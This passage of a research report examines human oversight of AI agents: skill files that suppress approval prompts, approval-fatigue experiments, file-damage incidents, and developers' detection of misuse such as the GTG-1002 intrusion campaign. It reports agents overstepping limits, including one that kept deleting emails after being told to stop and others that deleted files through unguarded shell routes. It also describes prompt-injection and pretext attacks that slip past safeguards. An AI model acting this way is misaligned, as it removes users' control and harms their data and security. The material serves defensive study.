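In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English-language skill files from public software repositories. They labelled about 2,100 passages by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest. About one file in 17, or some 88,000, contained at least one instruction that loosened human oversight. Nearly three times as many contained an instruction that tightened it, such as a rule to wait for explicit approval before releasing software. In a test, the classifier missed about four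 in ten loosening instructions and wrongly flagged fewer than it missed, so the true number of files that loosen oversight is probably higher.

Most of the loosening instructions worked in one of three ways. About 34% used command settings that suppress prompts or grant permission in advance, 27% told the agent not to ask for confirmation, and 16% told it to keep going where it would otherwise stop. Some had a good reason, such as letting automated tests run overnight. But 70% applied without conditions, so an instruction written for a test system would also apply when the agent worked on a live one.

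Skills that could do more damage did not have more protection. Sanko and Tian compared skill files with equal amounts of language about oversight. Files that installed software or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing an instruction that loosened oversight, and lower odds of containing one that tightened it.

The people who use these files rarely wrote the instructions in them. Among groups of near-identical skills that included an instruction loosening oversight, 2.4% accounted for half of all the copies. When people edited a copied skill, they left its oversight instructions unchanged 93% of the time. In these cases, a stranger, rather than the user or the agent, decided to drop a checkpoint, often without knowing what the user's agent could access.

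Sanko and Tian counted files, not runs, so their count does not measure how often agents load or follow these instructions. An instruction cannot remove a checkpoint that the harness enforces for every call, but it can tell the agent to use a setting that skips a checkpoint, such as the automatic checks that normally run before new code is saved.

### Evidence from outside software

There is little evidence from other fields. Software accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The sample included agents that retrieved patients' medical records and agents that traded cryptocurrency. Claude rated the autonomy of the record retrieval at 3.2 on a ten-point scale and the trading at 7.7. These scores allow a comparison of the two, but they do not show whether anyone approved a trade or checked a record.

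The best evidence on how companies in other fields deploy agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, then focused on 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. Of the systems whose builders reported where they were used, 44% were used at least partly in finance and banking. About 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five.

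Most of the teams interviewed also set the order of the agent's steps in advance. One health-care agent, which prepares requests for insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. A second model rates its confidence in each answer and sends doubtful cases to human experts, who judge these and a random sample of the rest.

These figures describe how builders designed their systems, not what people did when an agent stopped. Pan and colleagues recruited mostly through professional networks and events about agents, and do not give separate step counts for banks or hospitals. They finished collecting data in November 2025, so the limits may have loosened since.

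There seem to be no public counts of approvals and interruptions in finance, customer service or health care comparable to those for Claude Code. Vendors' examples add little. AWS describes an insurance agent that gathers evidence, calculates eligibility and drafts a decision, then waits for a person's sign-off in exceptional cases. The example shows what an insurer could build, but it doesn't show how often staff would refuse a draft.

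Habits from programming may not carry over to these fields. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but Pan and colleagues note that a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may come to light only when a payment fails or a patient's treatment is delayed. Someone who steps in only once a problem is visible would often be too late.

### Which decisions are moving to agents?

Approving individual actions is the decision people are most clearly giving up, at least in programming. Some users turn off approval prompts, and others let a reviewer agent answer them. But 2025 evidence from deployed business systems shows that builders in many fields still made agents stop after a few steps. They did this because they did not trust the agents to be reliable, so they may relax the limits as reliability improves.

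People still choose the goal. Agents take over part of the planning that follows, especially when the request is vague or the user knows little about the task.

People also still set permissions, but they are often not the people who use the agent. Administrators decide which actions need confirmation, and people who write skill files may influence whether an agent asks for approval at all. As approval requests become rarer, these earlier choices determine more of what an agent can do without anyone checking.

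People also still decide when to interrupt an agent, although they may need to do so less often as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the finding that experienced users interrupt more, because that finding compares new and experienced users per turn, whereas the staff figures count interventions per session at one company over time.

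People still decide whether to accept the result, but they may understand less of what they accept. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. If the agent also wrote those tests, the developer is relying on the agent to check its own work. Nearly half of those in Wu and colleagues' survey worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like their own.

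## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

People miss most harmful actions when they answer many approval requests and the harmful one is rare. In the largest experiment on this question, paid testers approved a dangerous command about six times out of seven. People seem to do better when the request shows the action's consequences, but they still approve a substantial share of harmful requests.

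### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts from the agent. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

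Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated approval system, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
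|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the machine block 943 commands, or 89.6%. The machine alone blocks 89.0%, so the person adds 0.6 percentage points.

The person adds so little partly because people did worse on the commands that auto mode missed. They caught 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%). If people's mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

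People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

If the number of prompts caused this fall, asking people to approve fewer actions could help them catch more harmful ones. Suppose a harmful action comes late in a long session, when a person who has answered every prompt has a 5% chance of catching it. Now suppose a filter removes most of the prompts but passes only a third of the harmful actions to the person. The person is less tired and catches 17% of that third, or nearly 6% of the total. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly concludes that, beyond some point, sending more actions for approval makes the system less safe.

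### How far the result applies

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. In the post that reports the experiment, it also announces that auto mode will become the default for most individual and team subscribers, and promotes the longer uninterrupted runs that this allows. The post does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether the selection favored a system built to block destructive commands. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of a long session.

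The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, and had nothing at stake, so they might have read less carefully than someone who could lose a year's work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

The experiment also covered only one kind of prompt, a request to run a command. It did not test whether people notice a harmful step in a plan or a wrong account number in a payment request. Because the command was clearly dangerous, the test mainly measured whether people were paying attention. Many real mistakes involve an action that would be fine in some circumstances but that the user did not want in this case. A person who remembers what they asked for should have an advantage in catching these mistakes.

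Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, suggests that auto mode is weaker in these cases. In Anthropic's test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The post calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August post still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

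Catching 89% of dangerous commands also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a system that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't report one for the experiment. In the earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. That is low enough for everyday use, although Anthropic has since changed the system.

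### How people answer real prompts

Data from real use of Claude Code fit the experiment but do not confirm it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them all.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests and disagree with them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often people catch harmful actions.

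Many users have skipped some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users have used that bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run almost any program on a computer.

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The direction of the difference fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more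 sessions for trivial problems in auto mode, the percentage for that mode would be misleadingly low.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action surveyed.

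### Do people protect themselves better with rules?

Before the prompts begin, users can write rules for what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests whether this helps. Yan preregistered the experiment, recording the planned analysis before collecting the data.

The main sample consisted of 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan called these seven actions overreach and compared three arrangements:

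- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant.
- **Written rules.** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 54% for those with automated review and 60% for those who answered every request. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who answered every request (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between written rules and automated review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

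The rules failed mainly because most of them, 114 of 140, told the assistant to ask the participant. When it asked, participants approved 67% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% among people who answered every request. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Some participants also approved actions they had earlier opposed. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them how the assistant should handle a set of example actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer answered "never" about an overreach action that later came up as a request. The rule-writers approved 24 of those requests.

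Automated review had a similar weakness. The model identified all seven overreach actions and sent them to each participant to approve or refuse, but participants approved 46% of them.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone may be glad to accept $12 travel insurance they didn't ask for, and nobody in the simulation could lose money or privacy. The recruitment was also flawed, because Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the written-rules group alone. But among the 94 participants from the first stage, the gap between written rules and approval of every action was even larger, at 25.0 points.

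The participants who wrote rules felt about as much in control as the others did, so a company could not rely on its users to notice this weakness.

### What went wrong when agents damaged files

Real accidents show how approval fails, though not how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In some, an agent erased a whole drive or leaked passwords. Others described a security flaw that had not yet caused harm.

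The researchers found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. The most common failure, in 80 cases, was that no one reviewed the action because the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, a prompt appeared but lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision. Some cases involved both problems.

The harness contributed to 218 cases, more than the user did. One common reason was that it controlled some ways of taking an action but not others. For example, a harness might block its own file-deletion tool but let the agent delete the file with a shell command without asking the user, so even a careful user would have no chance to refuse.

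These counts come from reports people published after an agent went wrong. Users who refuse a harmful command rarely write about it, so the reports can't show how many accidents requiring approval prevented.

### Why people approve harmful actions

Some approval prompts do not contain the information a person needs to judge the action, however carefully they read. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, which the prompt does not show.

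In other cases, the harm depends on something that happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks normal, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file breaks their rule.

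People pay less attention to approval prompts as they answer more of them, even when the prompts are clear. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

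Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some of these approvals may be due to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. This bias can affect even the first request. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Some of Anthropic's testers may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

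Loss of skill is a slower mechanism. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more work a machine takes over, the less its human operator practises that work and the less they know about its current state. The operator is therefore least prepared to step in when the machine fails, she said, which is when they are needed most.

Experiments that last an hour or less cannot test this argument, because skills fade over months or years, but they can test whether skill matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), advanced programmers found and fixed 57% of the hidden defects in an agent's code, while beginners fixed 17%. The experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact figures are uncertain. The result supports Bainbridge's premise that supervisors need skill, but it does not show that using agents erodes that skill.

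### Can people watch and interrupt instead?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can follow them, and the user has to supervise it while doing their own work. The paper concludes that overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight, because as they hand over more of the work, they practise less and understand less of what they approve.

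They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train models on it, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve. Later models may then write more confident and simplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that better tools can help but won't solve the problem, because tools can't cure the fatigue of a long session or give reviewers expertise they lack. Their argument about current prompts fits the experiments well. Their claim about lasting loss of skill rests mostly on research into other kinds of automation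 and AI, and they present the feedback loop as a risk rather than something they have observed.

By contrast, Dissanayake and colleagues hold that people can supervise an agent well without approving each action. They define effective oversight as recognizing when something needs a closer look and stepping in then, and they consider checking every action unnecessary and burdensome. On this view, a user who turns off approval prompts may still supervise well. Experienced users of Claude Code do interrupt the agent more often than new users, and 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

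Whether people disagree with an agent depends largely on whether they notice the right moment to do so. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent for short programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants resolved 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

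Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed visibly, but the extra caution this prompted seemed to fade quickly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between, though these numbers are small. Participants could also examine finished code for as long as they liked, while someone trying to stop an agent in the middle of a run has less time.

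Users may also notice harm too late to undo it. In the file-damage reports where users' awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately. But where recoverability was known, 40% of the damage was permanent. Interrupting an agent may not stop it either. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

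Watching an agent and interrupting it can therefore work when a failure is easy to see, the stop control works, and someone can undo what the agent has already done. For failures that are hard to notice or irreversible, the evidence supports Mitchell and colleagues' doubts.

### Which designs improve detection?

Giving reviewers more relevant information appears to help them catch harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

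| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| These details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

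Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organizing it is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The last screen did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

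These results probably overstate how often people would catch harmful actions in ordinary work, because half of the requests were harmful and volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. The best screen took twice as long as the simplest one. For someone who answers 200 requests a day, that would mean almost two hours of reviewing instead of less than one. More detailed screens are therefore more practical for a few important actions than for every command.

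In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people overlook small but serious errors in long lists of an agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues report that their improved display helped people find errors faster but also increased people's false confidence.

Yan's results show that asking people for approval less often, another common proposal, is not enough by itself. People who wrote rules received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet approved a larger share of the overreach they saw. A day of 18 actions may have been too short for fatigue to matter. Firm "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without relying on anyone's attention, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

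Automated checks have the strongest evidence for catching obvious harm. Besides Anthropic's experiment, this evidence includes a test by Hossain and colleagues of software that tracks where an agent's files came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. In 120 attack runs with one agent, the software cut harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6. Legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. But the software had a complete record of the agent's actions, which many real systems would not provide.

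An automated check can also decide when to involve a person. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it has blocked three suspicious actions in a row or 20 in a session. Yan's results suggest that the approval screen should explain why the request needs attention, because participants in the automated-review group, who saw neutral descriptions without a recommendation, approved almost half of the overreach.

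Making actions reversible can limit the harm from a missed warning. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them and shows the agent which files each command changed. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On routine tasks, the system needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. However, software simulated the user, so the experiment does not show whether people would spot the damage in the final review. A file system also cannot take back a password that the agent has already sent to someone else.

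Showing code changes directly may help people review actions before approving them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve several types of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review. But careful developers may both inspect comparisons and review risky actions closely, so the survey cannot show that the comparisons caused the difference.

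Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, but they do not test these measures with agents. Feedback might help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the study, and participants resolved 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterward. But every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain the improvement just as well.

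The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments were short and mostly artificial, a problem that Dhanorkar and colleagues identify in research on human oversight generally. None of them followed professional reviewers over weeks of real work in which harmful requests were rare. A company could collect some of the missing evidence. Like Anthropic's vendor, it could occasionally replace the text of a real prompt with a dangerous command that cannot run, and record how many of its staff refuse it.

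## How do human decisions help reveal misuse?

Human decisions help reveal misuse when they show what an operation is for. A command that scans a server looks the same in a lawful security test and in an attack, but the choice of target and the decision to copy its data often look different. The model's developer is usually best placed to notice misuse because the agent's requests pass through its systems. But it sees only part of an operation, and operators who leave more of the work to agents write fewer messages that could reveal their purpose.

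### What a developer can see

A developer that keeps an agent's requests and the model's replies can read what the operator asked for, what the agent did and much of what it found. The developer also knows when each request arrived and from which network address, and it usually has an email address and payment details for the account.

This can let a developer see misuse early. A social media company usually encounters an influence campaign, a covert effort to sway public opinion, once the posts are circulating. Anthropic may see the same campaign while its operators are still choosing targets and writing material. It can't follow the campaign after the posts go live, and it never sees planning that people do elsewhere. In a Russian-run campaign in the Central African Republic, reused templates and standing instructions indicated that most of the planning came before the first message to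 Claude.

Approvals that people give in the operator's own software may not reach the developer either. Some customers also have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep the content of their requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls this a "no-visibility" use, and says that OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose of a request when customers reach its models through another company's platform.

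How much anyone can see of an agent's activity depends largely on where the model and its tools run. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) compares four arrangements, drawing on published research and expert interviews. It is about AI systems that escape human control, but an agent leaves many of the same records when a criminal directs it.

| Where the agent runs | Who holds the records | What an outsider can see |
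|---|---|---|
| In a company's cloud account, using a developer's model | The developer has the requests, unless the customer has switched off logging. The company has the tool records | Almost nothing, unless someone exposes the records by mistake |
| Inside a product bought from a vendor | Mostly the vendor. Each customer sees only its own activity | The vendor's general security, but not the agent's work |
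| On the operator's computer, using a developer's model | The developer has the requests. The operator has the files and commands | Connections to the developer's servers |
| On the operator's computer, using a downloaded model | The operator alone | Close to nothing |

### Why small tasks hide a purpose

According to Anthropic, each task that GTG-1002's software gave Claude, such as testing passwords, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Security testers do the same things every day. A filter that judges one request at a time can stop an attack only if a single request reveals it.

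Later cases show the same weakness. An Iranian group used Claude to build spyware, and Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests. But Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers looked "individually mundane".

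Claude also helped write the buyer's briefings for a director, which described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The buyer had to explain to a superior what the purchases were for, and that explanation revealed the buyer's purpose more clearly than any of the purchases did.

Choosing a goal and approving an escalation can both reveal intent. A goal names a target and a result. An escalation, such as moving from mapping a network to breaking into it, raises the question of whether the network's owner consented. The steps between these decisions rarely raise that question, because they are much the same with or without consent.

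An approval step can also bring together information that was scattered across separate tasks. An answer such as "Yes, continue" reveals little by itself, but before a break-in, GTG-1002's operators reviewed a report that described both the weakness and the proposed attack. A developer that reads such a report has less to piece together. This is an inference from how the campaign worked, since Anthropic does not say that such a report led it to discover the campaign.

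People's statements about their own purpose are less reliable. Anthropic observes that in biological research, users who openly state malicious aims are often unsophisticated, because skilled ones describe a plausible purpose. Some researchers may not know what their programme is for. In May 2026, the company's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, and that choice was part of why Anthropic investigated further.

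### The signals in the GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic describes four signals from the GTG-1002 campaign. The first came from the human operators' decision to claim that they were testing defences for security firms. Logan Graham of Anthropic told a House hearing that the claim deceived the model into believing the tasks were ethical, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

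The claim to be testing defences was false, but genuine testers tell Claude the same thing. The claim looks more suspicious when a developer compares it with the activity that follows, because few security firms would have permission to test about 30 organisations at once, including government agencies in several countries.

Two other signals came from the way the agents worked. They sent several requests per second, too fast for a person, and read much more than they wrote. Anthropic takes this imbalance as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information instead of writing explanations for a person to read. Both signals indicate that people were not directing each step, but they don't indicate a crime, because an agent sorting a company's own archive would also work fast, read a lot and write little.

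The last signal was "the sustained nature of the attack," which Anthropic reports eventually triggered detection. By then, the group had used its false story to avoid detection for long enough to launch its campaign. Anthropic does not say which system detected the attack or how long the group had been active, so it is hard to judge how much the request rate contributed.

Detection also came too late to prevent a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It then improved its classifiers (models that sort requests by risk) and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

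### Fewer instructions, faster machines

Automation removes some evidence of intent and adds another kind. Suppose an operator makes six decisions in a campaign of 3,000 requests. Even if each decision produces its own message to the model, only 0.2% of the requests contain anything new from a person. An operator who directed every step would write far more and have many more chances to mention a victim or a motive.

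An agent that works alone for hours needs standing instructions, which can reveal misuse. Anthropic found influence operations that reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One decision by the operators thus gave the developer many copies of nearly the same text, which is easier to recognize than a new instruction each time.

The speed of requests is becoming less useful as evidence of misuse, since a fast, unattended agent may be fixing software. Bollinger and colleagues report that lawful programmers now send so much traffic to the leading developers that volume alone is not a reliable sign, and it stands out only when the scale or timing is unusual. The three experts they asked about behavioural signals all doubted that timing could reliably distinguish an autonomous system from one that a person directs.

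These experts put more trust in what a system produces, such as far more work than the task requires. Such excess may help identify an AI acting on its own, but a thorough agent could be working for a criminal or for a careful company. Another interviewee suggested just asking whether the output is harmful, whoever or whatever produced it.

Automatic alarms for unusual behaviour have a poor record too. After years of attempts to detect abnormal activity on servers and in browsers, a security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues, "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. A high request rate is therefore a better reason to examine an account than to ban it. Investigators can then check whom the agent is targeting and whether the operator had permission.

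### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on dangerous users. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match their activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

For each account, the researchers summarized the activity, listed the techniques involved and calculated a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. If the researchers had multiplied these elements, a zero for any one would have made the whole score zero, and someone who deliberately built working malware but had no known victim would have looked harmless. The score measures how much concern a case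 deserves, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also point to growth in techniques that attackers use after entering a network, such as listing its user accounts. But Anthropic may also have become better at finding users who do this kind of work, which could explain some of that growth too.

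Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. The risk score already included skill, so the researchers removed it before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, which means that skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was a similarly poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Whether someone used the chat product, the API or a coding agent also made little difference. Most of the accounts (80%) had misused Claude Code, a coding agent.

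The kind of help that users wanted mattered more. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised system to others. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This fits the view that escalation reveals more than preparation does, but the comparison may be partly circular because lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities in the scoring.

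GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although its 30 techniques were unremarkable. The median was 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out for its orchestration, meaning software that linked the stages of an attack so that Claude could carry them out with little human direction. This explanation is convincing for one case, but they could not count how many other accounts worked the same way because MITRE ATT&CK had no category for orchestration.

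The study also covers only people whom Anthropic caught. It leaves out operators who hid their work better or used other companies' models, and they may behave differently. It also doesn't compare the people it covers with lawful customers. A security tester might use many of the same techniques, so the results do not show how many innocent users a detector based on those techniques would flag.

### Checking who the user is

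Claude accepted GTG-1002's story about authorised testing without proof. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for proof from people who want fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants updated in October 2026, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Individuals and organisations |
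| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

Applicants must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

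OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak Trusted Access, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. It reviews applications before granting access. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or pass it on. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants also go through an identity check like those banks use.

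The developer can compare later activity with the results of these checks. If a hospital's security team is approved to test the hospital and its agent begins probing a foreign ministry, the developer has a clear reason to intervene. But this works only if the developer can see what the agent does. Anthropic therefore requires participants to let it retain their data, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models and use the program internally. OpenAI's scheme does not include zero data retention by default.

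Verification still depends partly on trust. Anthropic's guide calls for the company's own testers to confirm that each test is authorised, but not for a copy of every authorisation. Someone may also steal an approved account's access key and use it. People whose requests look ordinary do not need to apply for special access.

Outside these schemes, Anthropic can require identification when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Determined users may still return. The chikungunya grant application came through a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions registered under new identities.

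### When several companies each see a part

Operators often use more than one company's services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat activity "is seldom limited to one platform". Each developer may therefore see a few harmless-looking tasks but not the decisions that connect them.

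Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for a network of fraudulent dating apps, posing as invented people to at least 25,000 users who believed they were talking to humans. A second company's model suggested replies for real people the operator had hired to make the apps look authentic, and another model produced profile pictures. The instructions Claude received looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the operator's decisions to hide the AI and charge for its messages. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies, and with Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps.

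Information from outside the industry can matter as much. Anthropic first identified the campaign in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The investigators had independent evidence of who was involved.

Much of this sharing depends on companies choosing to do it. In December 2025, Graham told lawmakers that the industry needed "good and quick and sensitive channels" to report new AI threats to the government, and that companies also had to warn one another (Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*). One expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought voluntary sharing of AI safety data was "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it. Anthropic's disclosures show that a company will share findings about cases it has already investigated, but giving outsiders regular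 access to internal records would be a much larger step.

### Models on the operator's own machines

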